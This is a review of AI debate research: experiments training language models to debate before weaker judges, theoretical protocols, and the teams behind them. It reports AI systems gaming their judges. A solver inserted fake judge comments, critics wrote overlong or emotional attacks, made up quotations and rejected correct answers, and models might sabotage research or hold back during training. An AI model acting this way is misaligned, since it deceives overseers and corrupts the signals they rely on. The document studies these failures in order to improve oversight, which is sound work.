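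The most puzzling result is that replies rarely help, although the original theory depends on them. In the studies by Khan and colleagues, DeepMind and Palaestra, judges did about as well after opening statements as after several rounds. One possible reason is that the debaters in all three studies were ordinary chat models following instructions, and none had learned through repeated debates how to use later turns. Kenton and colleagues thought trained debaters might use them better.

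## Experiments that train models to debate

Most of the AI debaters in these experiments only followed written instructions. The 2018 proposal was to train a model by having it debate many thousands of times, with each win making it more likely to argue the same way again. Training is a harder test because it can teach the debaters to exploit the judge.

Suppose a judge accepts wrong answers slightly more often when they sound confident. A model that only follows instructions will occasionally benefit from this. A model in training will use confident language more each time it is rewarded, until nearly every answer sounds confident and the judge's verdicts are much less informative. This is reward hacking, which raises the training reward without improving the work. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post about experiments at Google DeepMind, Brown-Cohen and Kenton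 suspect that strong optimisation against any fixed judge will find such flaws, however intelligent the judge is. Debate adds an opponent who gains by exposing the trick, but the opponent has to persuade the same judge and can learn tricks too.

Training also changes what counts as success. The prompted experiments mostly measured how often the judge was right. But a company can train a model with debate and then deploy only the model's first answer, as Brown-Cohen and Kenton propose. In that case, training succeeds if it improves those first answers.

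### Anthropic's attempt with Claude 2

Ansh Radhakrishnan's progress update for Anthropic (2023) describes an early attempt in which two copies of Claude 2 argued about QuALITY stories hidden from the judge. Each wrote a single statement without seeing the other's. In earlier work at Anthropic, models had failed to engage with their opponents and had lost coherence over several rounds. The judge, also based on Claude 2, scored both answers, and the gap between the scores was the winning statement's reward and the losing statement's penalty. Radhakrishnan trained the judge alongside the debaters, using the correct answers to 1,586 questions.

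The judge's accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1% to 77.7% over fifty training steps. A second judge, trained on the same questions without arguments, stayed at about 67%, so the first judge hadn't just become better at guessing. The debaters also improved, by about 100 Elo points according to the NYU slides, which means that the trained version should beat the original in about 64% of debates.

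These two improvements may be largely unrelated. The accuracy figures average over debaters of every strength and compare the judge at different points in its training. At each of those points, stronger debaters made no clear difference to the judge's accuracy. The experiment showed that a judge can learn to read debates better, but not that training debaters to win makes their debates more informative. Radhakrishnan thought the models might not be capable enough yet.

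### NYU's self-play experiment

At NYU, Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael trained debaters in five stages while keeping the judge fixed, and published the results in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. The questions again came from QuALITY, and the judge saw only the parts of each text that the debaters quoted.

1. The team fine-tuned GPT-4-Turbo on the verdicts of human judges from the earlier NYU and Khan experiments. Before this, GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident and sided with a lone consultant 72% of the time.
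2. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, a small open model, to imitate human and GPT-4 debaters from the same two experiments.
3. The model debated copies of itself. At each of its two turns, the side in training wrote two alternative speeches, and the debate branched. The judge read every branch to the end. A speech's reward was the judge's average confidence in that side over all the branches that followed from it.
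4. The team trained the model to prefer the better speech in each pair.
5. They repeated the third and fourth stages with the improved model. Each of the two passes added 7,512 pairs of speeches.

The fourth stage used a variant of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains a model on pairs of texts without a separate reward model. Standard DPO records only which text is better. The NYU version also used the size of the difference, by setting the target probability of preferring speech $y_0$ to speech $y_1$ at

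$$P(y_0 \succ y_1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\gamma\,(r(y_0) - r(y_1))}},$$

where $r$ is a speech's reward and $\gamma$ was 7 for debate. If the judge ends up 80% confident after one speech and 60% after the other, the target is about 0.80. If the figures are 61% and 60%, it is only 0.52, so a trivial difference has almost no effect. Standard DPO would have treated the two cases alike.

The fully trained debater beat the version from the second stage in 82.5% of debates. The judge's accuracy on 433 test questions was four percentage points higher when trained debaters argued. The reported p-value is below one in a million. A four-point gain on 433 questions could produce a p-value that low only if the test counted several debates about each question. Debates about the same story aren't independent, so the evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests, but the gain is probably real.

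Training a consultant, by contrast, did not make the judge more accurate, although the consultant convinced the judge about half the time, up from 36%. Trained debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story, while trained consultants seemed to quote less, and 98% of what they quoted in their second speech had already appeared in their first. When Arnesen and colleagues tried a different judge, GPT-4o, the debaters who had won most with the first judge also won most with the second (a correlation of 0.98), but for consultants the correlation was only 0.51. Much of what the consultants had learned seems to have worked only on the judge they trained against, which is an early sign of reward hacking.

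To find out where debate's advantage came from, the team compared it with three forms of consultancy.

| What the judge read | Judge right |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| A consultant for each side, in separate sessions with the scores averaged | 72% |
| A consultant for each side, in one transcript | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Of the nine-point gap between consultancy and debate, four points come from hearing a case for each side and three from reading the two cases together. At most two come from the speakers answering each other. Debates with one speech per side, which allow no replies, were as accurate as debates with two. The DeepMind researchers had hoped in 2024 that trained debaters would make better use of their later turns, but these debaters didn't, perhaps because an 8-billion-parameter model is bad at rebuttal.

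The extra forms of consultancy had already proved useful in an earlier progress report from NYU's Alignment Research Group. It described sixteen debaters of varying skill, made from different models, training data and best-of-N settings. The judge was more accurate with the more skilled debaters, but also when those debaters acted as consultants. Without that comparison, the team could easily have attributed to debate an improvement that came from using better models.

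Arnesen's group used open models and published its code to help people outside the big labs do this kind of research. At least one team, Elasky and colleagues, ran its debates on an extended version of that code.

### Solvers and critics in 2026

Two teams asked nearly the same question in 2026. One was Lennie Wells, Joan Velja, Shi Feng and Jacob Pfau. The other was at Google DeepMind, where Zachary Kenton had also led the 2024 study of nine tasks. The paper behind the DeepMind blog post is by Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdicts supply the reward.)

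In both experiments, a solver answered a mathematics problem, a critic attacked the answer, and a weaker judge decided whether the answer was correct. One model learned to play both solver and critic. In the DeepMind experiment, the judge gave eight separate verdicts on each answer. If six favoured the solver, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

Researchers can check answers in mathematics, but neither team used the true answers in debate training. Both teams used them only to measure the results and, in a separate run, to reward the solver directly for being right. That run gave a rough upper limit, and a solver trained without a critic served as the baseline.

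| | Wells and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Solver and critic | Qwen3-30B | A model in the class of Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Main judge | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
| Problems | The harder part of MATH, a public set | A private set like the American Invitational Mathematics Examination |
| Limit on the critic | 768 tokens per turn (over 500 words) | 50, 100 or 150 words |
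| Solver's accuracy | Rose | Rose, then stayed near its peak |
| Judge's reliability | Fell sharply in the longer debates | Stayed stable for much longer than without a critic |

### Reward hacking at DeepMind

Without a critic, DeepMind's solver soon learned to cheat by inserting comments that appeared to come from the judge or a critic. About 90% of its answers contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The solver also used authoritative language and sometimes declared a problem flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial. The solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then declined.

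The team tracked the damage to the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient,

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}},$$

where $a$ and $b$ count the right and wrong answers that the judge accepted, and $c$ and $d$ count the right and wrong answers that it rejected. A perfect judge scores 1. A judge who guesses at random scores about 0 no matter how often it accepts, so this measure avoids the objection to macro-F1 in the Palaestra experiments. The MCC fell steadily without a critic, but with one it stayed stable for much longer.

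The solver's best accuracy was 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one and 77.3% when it trained on the true answers. The share of the gap that debate recovered is

$$\frac{74.74 - 72.63}{77.30 - 72.63} \approx 0.45.$$

The 45% in the paper's summary amounts to about two percentage points and is imprecise. The upper limit comes from a single run, with an interval that extends down to 75.9%. If the true limit were 75.9%, the same two points would be about two-thirds of the gap. Kenton and colleagues also warn that they counted several attempts at one problem as independent, which overstates their statistical confidence.

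The team considers it more important that accuracy stayed near its peak. A developer training a model on mathematics can check the answers and stop at the peak, but on tasks that nobody can check, a model that passes its peak will get worse without anyone noticing. This is a good argument, though debate training was also slower. The team cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep training stable, and only about half of each batch trained the solver, so the delay in hacking could come partly from the solver learning less per step.

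Another experiment suggests why hacking is so hard to avoid. When the team trained on a fifth of the problems, the solver that learned from true answers did much worse on new problems than on old ones. The solver that learned from the judge had a smaller gap in reward. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a trick that fools the judge tends to work on every question, whereas mathematical skill is more specific. If so, training on a few questions where the judge is easily fooled could lead the solver to use the same tricks on all the others.

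### Critics that fool the judge

In DeepMind's first experiments, the critic had no word limit. The judge preferred longer critiques, so the critic wrote longer and longer ones and won on almost every problem. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy collapsed. The team then penalised critiques above a set length, which restored the balance but may stop a critic from explaining a subtle error properly. They think a critic will learn to hack the judge unless the rules prevent it.

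Even with the limit, critics sometimes used bold type and capital letters, and insisted that an answer contained a catastrophic flaw. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept some dishonesty from the critic, since its job is to find the best case against an answer and only the solver's first answer matters in the end. But they say the behaviour doesn't inspire confidence.

The critic's instructions had little effect on how it behaved by the end of training. In most runs, the team told it to be an honest broker who confirms correct answers. Early in training it often did, but by the end it almost never conceded, because it was rewarded only when the judge rejected the answer. Critics with more combative instructions ended up behaving the same way. The Palaestra results came from a critic that was free to agree, but if training rewards such a critic only for rejections, it will probably stop agreeing.

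The same pressure also helped when the team told the solver to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and the solver reached about the same peak accuracy as usual. This is a mild test, since the model was only following a prompt and had no established tendency to deceive.

Wells and colleagues let the critic write much more, and their results clearly show the hacking. In the longer version of their debates, the critic spoke twice and went last. It learned to use harsh, emotional language to declare every answer inadequate. Sometimes it agreed with the solver in its first turn, then attacked the answer in its second, when the solver could no longer reply. After about fifty training steps, the weak judge was rejecting more and more correct answers.

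Surprisingly, the solver kept improving. This is possible because training compares several attempts at the same problem. Suppose a misled judge accepts only 10% of right answers and 2% of wrong ones. Right answers still get five times the average reward of wrong ones, so the solver learns to prefer them. With the weak judge, debate produced better solvers than training without a critic, but worse ones than training on the true answers. When the judge was as strong as the debaters, all the methods did about equally well. The ranking is tentative because the results come from one random seed and the researchers had put more work into the debate prompts than into the baseline prompts.

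### Whether staff ties explain the difference

One paper's main result is that debate reduces reward hacking, and the other's is that the critic hacks the judge. Both teams had links to Irving, so who was on each team doesn't readily explain the difference.

Wells and Velja did their project at MATS, a programme that pairs newer researchers with mentors, and their mentors were Feng and Pfau. Pfau's MATS profile page, *Jacob Pfau*, lists him as a research scientist at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and a doctoral student at NYU. By the time of his talk on AISI's research plans, he was on its alignment team and working on debate (Pfau (2025), *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, which covers debate protocols among other things). The launch post for Sequent, the nonprofit also known as Resolution, lists both Pfau and Irving in the founding team. Irving does not seem to have employed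 either of the two people who did most of the work, but a member of his circle supervised them.

Jonah Brown-Cohen worked on the 2026 experiments at DeepMind, where Irving had once led a team. He had written two papers on the theory of debate with Irving. Both studies are therefore at least partly connected to the founding team, and neither can represent outside work in a comparison.

These links may help explain why two teams chose similar experiments at about the same time. Wells's team was interested in giving the debaters different roles partly because of recent theory published by Brown-Cohen and Irving. But anyone could have read that theory, so even here the personal tie may not have been necessary.

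The differences in results have more ordinary explanations, and the most convincing is the length of the critiques. DeepMind's critic also took over the game when nothing limited it, so the two teams probably saw the same behaviour and one of them found a rule that contained it. The order of turns also matters, since the critic had the last word in Wells's longer debates and the solver had it in DeepMind's longer version.

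Kenton and colleagues emphasise the choice of problems instead. Wells's model could already solve most of MATH before training, so it had little left to learn. They think this is why Wells's team limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens. DeepMind had a harder private set of problems, on which its model still had room to improve. It also updated all of the model's parameters, and ran the baseline three times and debate four times. Wells's team estimated that one run cost about $250, so repeating four set-ups three times each would have cost about $3,000. In the Wells team's experiments, a stronger judge delayed the hacking, so DeepMind's better judge probably helped.

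Nobody has rerun Wells's experiment with a 100-word limit, which would be an inexpensive way to distinguish between these explanations. Until someone does, money, data and one rule about length explain the difference better than the staff's ties to the founding team do.

### When a rebuttal helps

DeepMind also found a case in which replies seem to matter. The team weakened the judge by switching off its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than fifty words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. With this judge, adding a critic helped, and letting the solver rebut the critic helped further. The rebuttal brought the solver's accuracy almost up to the level reached with the normal judge and no rebuttal. With the normal judge, the rebuttal had no benefit.

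This could partly explain why replies made so little difference in the prompted studies, since a judge that can largely work out the answer for itself may not need them. However, the replies weren't the careful refutations that the 2018 theory describes. With the weakened judge, the critic made up quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and the solver replied in bold and capital letters. The judge did pay more attention to the mathematics after reading both, but Kenton and colleagues don't have a detailed explanation of why debate protects the judge.

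### Best-of-N as a stand-in for training

Dewi Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, a research group in London, tested similar questions in 2026 without training any models. For each problem, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. At the end of every branch, a weaker judge gave the probability that the solver was right. The researchers could then calculate what would happen if the solver, the critic or both picked their best option from a sample.

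Suppose the judge gives solution X a score of 0.9 and solution Y a score of 0.8 without a critique. One critique of X would lower its score to 0.8 and another to 0.3. One critique of Y would lower its score to 0.7 and another to 0.6. With no critic, the solver picks X. If the critic always uses the most damaging critique, the solver picks Y, because Y scores 0.6 and X scores 0.3. The solver also picks Y if the critic chooses at random, because Y averages 0.65 and X averages 0.55. In this example, adding a critic changes the solver's choice, but making the critic better at winning doesn't change it again.

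The experiments covered 28 problems in programming, visual puzzles and formal mathematical proofs. When the solver picked the option the judge liked best, its accuracy on programming fell as the number of options grew, a small-scale case of reward hacking. Adding a critic countered this, but picking the critic's most effective arguments made no measurable difference. A rebuttal round helped on programming and puzzles but reduced accuracy on proofs. The gains on programming and puzzles weren't just due to the extra text, because a solver given a matching allowance of extra thinking did worse than debate.

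The result for critics fits poorly with the theory of debate, which relies on both sides improving together. It also conflicts with preliminary experiments at DeepMind, in which training a solver against a critic that didn't learn was no better than training without a critic. Kenton and colleagues concluded that the solver and critic have to train together.

Both findings could be right. A solver in training can learn over thousands of problems what a fixed critic tends to miss, and then rely on it. Best-of-N starts afresh on each problem, so the solver can't learn a general trick, and DeepMind's evidence suggests that general tricks are the main danger. Gould's team acknowledges this limitation. They also say that their estimates rest on a limited pool of solutions and critiques and are too noisy to detect a small benefit. A better critic, they add, may become useful only once the solver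 has learned to beat an ordinary one.

The method is cheap only compared with training a frontier model. It needs more than 52,000 model calls and about $500 for each problem, or roughly $14,000 for 28 problems. Its advantage is that researchers can vary one player at a time without having to get a training run to work.

Arcadia's work isn't an independent check on Wells's experiment, because Pfau mentored both projects. Draganov and Robertson, who helped set up Arcadia's alignment team, write in *Learnings from starting an AI safety research team* that the team began with funding from AISI's alignment project and works closely with AISI's alignment team.

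### Prover-estimator debate with small models

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026), two Harvard researchers, tested a more elaborate form of debate, apparently working from the published theory alone. Brown-Cohen, Irving and a colleague had designed this form, called prover-estimator debate, to deal with obfuscated arguments. A prover splits a claim into smaller claims, and an estimator says how likely each one is to be true. The prover then picks one to split further, ideally one that the estimator has badly misjudged. Guan and Hou trained Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters to play both roles on QuALITY questions, and stronger commercial models checked the final claims.

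The theory assumes several things about the players, and none of them held.

| What the theory assumes | What happened |
|---|---|
| The estimator gives accurate probabilities | Its errors varied widely and didn't consistently shrink |
| Smaller claims support the larger one | They drifted away from it |
| The prover learns its best strategy | It barely changed, and its reward stayed near or below zero |
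| The checks at the end are reliable | They were noisy and only weakly related to the truth |

Guan and Hou conclude that ordinary training may not find honesty even if it is the best strategy in theory. Irving's colleagues share this concern. Sequent's founders write that debate is useless if practical training can't reach its safe equilibria.

The experiment is weak evidence for that claim, though. Guan and Hou call the failures structural rather than a matter of scale, but they also list small models, shallow debates and limited computing power among the likely causes. Training the largest model for 120 iterations took four days. In the main set-up, the prover was due an update only once every five iterations for at most 100 iterations, or about 20 updates. Guan and Hou also write that the players settled into strategies that exploit the estimator, which is hard to reconcile with a prover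 that hardly changed from its starting point. Since the players barely learned the game, the experiment can't show whether competent players would end up honest.

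## Theory, and the teams that produced it

Prover-estimator debate, which Guan and Hou tried to train, belongs to a small body of theory that Irving has co-written since 2018 with changing colleagues at OpenAI, DeepMind and AISI. If researchers moving between organizations mattered for debate research, the effect should be easiest to see here. The work started with experiments in which people argued about physics and the dishonest side repeatedly avoided being caught.

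### Physics questions at OpenAI

In the second half of 2019, Elizabeth Barnes, Christiano, Long Ouyang and Irving ran debates at OpenAI on questions from the book *Thinking Physics*. One question was whether the water level falls, rises or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside melts. It stays the same, because floating ice pushes aside its own weight of water and the bubble weighs almost nothing. But a confident physicist could probably convince most people of a different answer.

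*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes an original plan much like the later experiments at NYU. Debaters would write short statements, crowdworkers would judge the transcripts, and the team would compare the judges' accuracy with two baselines. One was their accuracy before reading anything, and the other was their accuracy after reading a single explanation of either the right or the wrong answer, which is nearly consultancy. The team also tried questions about a text that only the debaters could read in full, as NYU and Khan's group did later.

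OpenAI's researchers gave up on both crowdworkers and hidden texts. The crowdworkers rushed, and even smart, motivated judges who questioned the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate didn't reliably find the right answer. Hidden texts seemed less useful than physics, which makes the judge deal with unfamiliar concepts. Instead of making statistical comparisons, the team set a target that judges should be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with a debate. This let the team test a new set of rules quickly, but without the comparisons it couldn't show how much debate helped.

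The dishonest debaters mostly won by evasion. They ignored questions, pretended not to understand them, and steered the discussion back to their strongest point. Sometimes they made only true claims but framed the problem misleadingly.

To stop this, the researchers made the debate narrower with each round. Each side made an argument of two to four claims in at most 250 characters, then objected to parts of the other's argument. A debater could concede an objection or challenge it, and a challenged objection became the subject of the next round. The judge decided the whole debate based on the last round. When more than one objection was challenged, the team let the dishonest debater choose which one to pursue, to make the test harder.

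The narrowing exposed another problem. Suppose a dishonest debater in the ice cube example writes, "The bubble adds to the cube's volume, so losing it lowers the water." If "volume" means the whole cube, the first half is true but the second doesn't follow. If it means the part under water, the first half is false, because the cube's weight determines how much of it sits under water. The debater can use whichever meaning the honest side isn't attacking, and 250 characters leave little room to rule this out in advance.

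The team responded with cross-examination, which let a debater ask a copy of the opponent, frozen at the moment of writing a statement, what the statement meant. The copy had to answer without knowing which attack would follow, and copies couldn't confer with each other. People can't be copied, so one practical version of the game used teams of two. In the example, the honest side would ask which volume the opponent meant, then show the judge either the answer or two conflicting answers.

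Cross-examination also makes debate stronger in theory. Christiano and Barnes proved that it raises the limit from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose solutions may be exponentially long. Copies of a debater that can't talk to each other have to give consistent answers about such a solution, like suspects questioned separately. The judge can therefore test the solution in a few places without anyone writing it all out.

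### Arguments too big for either debater

The next flaw was much harder to fix. Under the rules, an argument stood if the opponent couldn't show what was wrong with it. A dishonest debater could therefore make up an obfuscated argument, a very large one with a small mistake somewhere inside. The honest debater might be sure there was a mistake but be unable to find it.

Someone can know that an argument is wrong without knowing where the error is. For example, dividing $2^{90}$ by 91 leaves a remainder of 64. If 91 were prime, the remainder would be 1, so 91 is not prime, but this calculation doesn't show what divides it. Suppose Alice claims that 91 is prime because no number from 2 to 9 divides it. She splits this into two claims, one for the numbers from 2 to 5 and one for those from 6 to 9. Bob knows from the remainder that one of these claims is false. With a number as small as 91, he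 can try the possible divisors and find 7.

A computer can still do the remainder test quickly on a 600-digit number that is the product of two 300-digit primes, but there is no known practical way to find the factors. Alice makes the same argument about all the smaller numbers and keeps splitting the range in half. Reaching a single number takes about a thousand splits. Bob has to guess which half contains the factor each time, so his chance of reaching it is about one in $2^{1000}$. If he guesses wrong once, he is left attacking a true claim.

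Bob could save himself here by explaining the remainder test to the judge. A debater faced with a sprawling argument about physics may have no such shortcut. Changing the rules so that a debater loses whenever the judge can't check an argument would also punish honest debaters whose arguments are true but long.

Irving told 80,000 Hours in June 2026 that this problem could affect any form of scalable oversight, not just debate, and that his field doesn't have a good solution. Although he was on the team that found the problem, he said he hadn't fully understood it until a couple of years earlier.

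### Debaters with limited computing power

The proof in the 2018 proposal assumed that debaters had unlimited computing power. In 2023 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras, all then at Google DeepMind, published doubly-efficient debate, a version for debaters with realistic limits. It applies to questions that people could settle by following written instructions for a very long time and making many small judgement calls. The debaters carry out the instructions, and the judge steps in at most once.

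Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, restate the protocol, which runs roughly as follows.

1. Alice states the probability that a human judge would answer yes at the next step.
2. Alice and Bob jointly produce a random number between 0 and 1, so that neither can steer it.
3. If the number is no higher than Alice's probability, the record says yes. Otherwise it says no.
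4. If Bob thinks that Alice's probability is wrong, he stops the debate. The judge tests that one step by sampling human answers to it, and rules for or against her.
5. If Bob never stops the debate, the last entry in the record is the answer.

Suppose a step asks whether a paragraph supports its conclusion, and 70% of people would say yes. Alice says 0.7, the random number is 0.42, and the recorded answer is yes. If she had said 0.95 to make a yes more likely, Bob would have stopped the debate and won.

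The judge's work doesn't grow with the number of steps, which is the main attraction. But it can still be enormous. In the version that Holland and colleagues give, the judge takes

$$r = 192\,d^2 \log 100$$

samples, where $d$ is $150K$ rounded up and $K$ measures how much small errors in the steps can change the final answer. With $K = 1$, $d$ is 150 and $r$ is at least 20 million. Each sample may require a human answer. With $K = 100$ the number is ten thousand times larger. Researchers often choose the constants in a proof for convenience, and better ones may well exist, but as written the protocol is a long way from something a company could run with people.

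Doubly-efficient debate also avoids obfuscated arguments only by limiting what Alice may do. She has to follow agreed instructions, and Bob can check every step by carrying it out himself. The problem was hard in the physics debates because the debaters could use any argument they liked.

### Allowing the honest side to be unsure

The 2025 protocol, prover-estimator debate, is meant to restore that freedom. Alice is now the prover and Bob the estimator, so he gives probabilities for her smaller claims instead of having to say which is false. Brown-Cohen and Piliouras were still at DeepMind, but Irving had moved to AISI.

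To see why this helps, suppose Alice's argument has 100 steps, all of which must be true, and one is false. Neither debater knows which. In ordinary debate Bob has to attack a step, and 99 times out of 100 he picks a true one. In the new game he can say that each step is 99% likely to be true. Treating the steps as independent, he can then put the probability of the whole argument at

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37.$$

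Bob can doubt the conclusion without claiming to know where the mistake is. To beat him, Alice has to pick a step whose probability he has badly misjudged. She doesn't know where the mistake is either, so the obfuscation no longer helps her.

The same example shows the protocol's main weakness. If Bob raised each probability from 99% to 100%, the probability of the whole argument would rise from 37% to 100%, so tiny errors in his estimates decide the result. The protocol therefore needs a stability assumption, which excludes arguments this sensitive to small changes. A conclusion that depends on the average of 100 pieces of evidence would suit the protocol, since changing each by one percentage point changes the average by only one point.

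Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, write that they believe the protocol avoids obfuscated arguments. They point out that it gives no answer when stability fails, so instability makes it less useful but doesn't produce false answers. Its usefulness therefore depends on how many important questions have stable arguments. A long mathematical proof looks like an unfavourable case, because one bad step invalidates the whole proof. This probably explains why Irving could still say in 2026 that there was no good solution.

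### A safety case built on debate

Buhl and colleagues also tried to work out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. They sketched a safety case, a structured argument that a particular system is safe in a particular setting. All four authors worked at AISI, though Marie Buhl also had a post at the Centre for the Governance of AI and Pfau was also at NYU.

They imagine an AI company that uses an agent to do AI research, where the agent might sabotage the work by reporting false results. One copy of the agent answers questions but can't run code. Another works for perhaps twelve hours in a datacentre with no outside connection, doing what would take a person one or two weeks, and then sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the datacentre.

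The argument that this is safe has four parts.

1. Debate training has brought the models close to the game's equilibrium.
2. At such an equilibrium, the system gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. Further training during use keeps that share below a set limit.
4. At that rate of error, the system can't cause unacceptable harm.

The theory of debate mostly concerns the second part. The fourth depends on the setting being low-stakes, meaning that no small number of bad decisions can do much damage. In that case, and with a perfect training signal, a known result from Christiano limits the total harm over $T$ decisions to about

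$$\rho\, k \sqrt{T},$$

where $\rho$ is the most harm one decision can do and $k$ is the delay before retraining. If $T$ rises from 100 to 10,000, this limit rises only tenfold, so the average harm per decision falls. If a single decision can be catastrophic, $\rho$ is so large that the limit is worthless.

The sketch also assumes that human judgements reward right answers reliably enough, and that the models don't hold back during training. A model could avoid trying some kinds of counterargument so that training never rewards them, which is called exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how to rule this out. They suggest, among other things, freezing Alice and training Bob further. If her reward hardly falls, she was probably already playing about as well as she could. But Bob may be holding back too, which would make the test less reliable.

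They don't claim that anyone could make a convincing case of this kind today. The first part looks especially doubtful after the 2026 training experiments, in which critics learned to attack correct answers. Still, the sketch is useful in a way another protocol wouldn't be, because it shows which failures would matter and which a developer could tolerate.

### How much the judge has to read

In *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues study how little of a debate a judge needs to read. They define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits, from the question or the transcript, that a judge must read to decide a yes-or-no question correctly. The transcript can be any length.

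The basic method is simple. Suppose a circuit of about a million logic gates ($2^{20}$) can answer the question. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob either accepts her record or gives the number of a gate whose output doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads that number, which takes 20 bits, and then reads Alice's values for the gate and its two inputs. That makes 23 bits in total. For a circuit of size $s$, the number is

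$$\log_2 s + 3,$$

so a circuit a thousand times larger needs only about ten more bits.

The main theorem extends this to every problem that an ordinary debate can settle. In an ordinary debate, the judge's final decision is itself a computation, so Alice can write that out as well and Bob can point to a mistake in it. The judge then reads a number of bits that grows only as $\log n$, where $n$ is the length of the question. (Strictly, the theorem covers PSPACE/poly, which also allows a limited amount of fixed advice for each length of question.)

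No method can do much better. If a judge reads $\ell$ bits, choosing each after seeing the previous ones, the verdict can depend on at most $2^\ell$ different bits across all the sequences the judge might read. If the answer depends on all $n$ bits of the question, then $2^\ell \ge n$, so $\ell \ge \log_2 n$.

The result is neat mathematics, but the title overstates it. In the proof, the debaters have unlimited computing power, the judge never makes a mistake, and checking a logic gate takes no judgement. A person judging a long debate usually has to read a good deal of the text around a disputed sentence to understand it. The theorem suggests that judges don't need to read everything, but it doesn't establish how much time they would need.

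The paper also gives complexity theorists a reason of their own to care about debate. If someone proved that a problem in NP needs at least $\log_2 n + 6$ bits, the formula above would give

$$\log_2 n + 6 \le \log_2 s + 3, \quad\text{so}\quad s \ge 8n.$$

The best bound anyone has proved for an explicit problem of this kind is about $5n$, so this would be a breakthrough in a famous area of the subject. Of the six authors, Ilan Newman came from the University of Haifa, Mario Szegedy from Rutgers, and the rest from DeepMind and AISI.

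### Who moved and who stayed

The table shows where the authors worked.

| Work | Irving's employer | Other authors' employers |
|---|---|---|
| Physics debates, 2019 | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Doubly-efficient debate, 2023 | Google DeepMind | Google DeepMind |
| Prover-estimator debate, 2025 | AISI | Google DeepMind |
| Safety case, 2025 | AISI | AISI, with second posts at the Centre for the Governance of AI and NYU |
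| Debate query complexity, 2026 | AISI | AISI, Google DeepMind, Haifa, Rutgers |

Irving worked at Google Brain before he joined OpenAI in 2017. AISI's staff page, *Geoffrey Irving*, gives his title as chief scientist. He told 80,000 Hours that he joined the British government mainly to influence policy, and that he left because it was better for his partner to be back in the United States. Neither decision seems to have had much to do with debate, so they are slightly better evidence than usual about the effects of researchers' moves, since he wasn't leaving a place where the research had stalled.

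Debate research continued at DeepMind after he left. Brown-Cohen and Piliouras stayed and kept writing theory with him, and Kenton led the experiments there in 2024 and 2026. Resolution argued at its launch that research goes fastest when people share a building, but two of the five results in the table came from authors in different organisations. He, Brown-Cohen and Piliouras had already worked together at DeepMind, so this may only show that a good collaboration can continue after someone moves.

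The new organisation started on 10 June 2026, when Irving, Alex HT and colleagues announced it in *Sequent*. About two weeks later it changed its name to Resolution because a friend and former colleague of Irving's had just launched a software-verification company called Sequent, as he explained in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*.

The launch post lists seven founders. Irving, Pfau and Alex Holness-Tofts came from AISI, and the other four came from Timaeus, a group that studies how neural networks learn. Of the two who came with Irving, only Pfau had worked on debate. Holness-Tofts had run strategy and operations for AISI's research fund, the Alignment Project, according to his MATS profile page. More researchers from AISI's alignment team were due to follow, but the post doesn't give their names or number. The organisation planned to have 40 to 80 staff within two years.

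The founders initially hoped to raise $100–150 million. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports a base of $108 million, which is within that range, and up to $52 million more depending on hiring and computing needs. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, was the only initial source of money and confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation.

Debate is only part of scalable oversight, which is one of several areas this money supports. Resolution also plans to work on learning theory, the personalities that models pick up in training, and philosophy. *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* describes a group that studies concepts, trust and game theory.

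AISI's fund was also for alignment in general. AISI's *Announcing the Alignment Project* put it at over £15 million in July 2025, and the Resolution launch post gives £30 million. OpenAI, Irving's first employer in this field, contributed $7.5 million to the programme at AISI, his third employer (OpenAI, *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*).

### Theory written elsewhere

Outsiders were working on debate theory as early as 2019, when Vojtěch Kovařík and Ryan Carey, at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, published *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* They studied a simple model in which debaters take turns revealing true features of the world and the judge updates on each one. As in the digit game, debaters cannot invent evidence, but they can still gain by confusing the judge or by stalling.

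On some questions, such a judge learns nothing about the answer until the debate has revealed every feature. If the question is whether an odd number of features is present, and each feature is as likely to be present as absent, the judge stays at fifty-fifty until the last one is revealed. The 2018 theory avoids this by letting debaters make claims about whole groups of features, which the opponent can challenge. Kovařík and Carey hadn't worked in an originator's team, but Oxford's institute was a centre of a small field, so they may well have been in contact with people at OpenAI.

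*Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (2023), by Xinyi Chen, Angelica Chen, Dean Foster and Elad Hazan, studied how a debater could learn to play well, a question Irving's papers mostly left aside. Standard methods for learning a game need computing time that grows with the number of possible moves. They are infeasible for debate, since 26 letters and a space allow about $10^{358}$ possible statements of 250 characters. The paper's algorithm has access to an oracle, which stands in for an AI model that can find good moves, and needs time that grows with the logarithm of that number, which is only about 1,200 in base 2.

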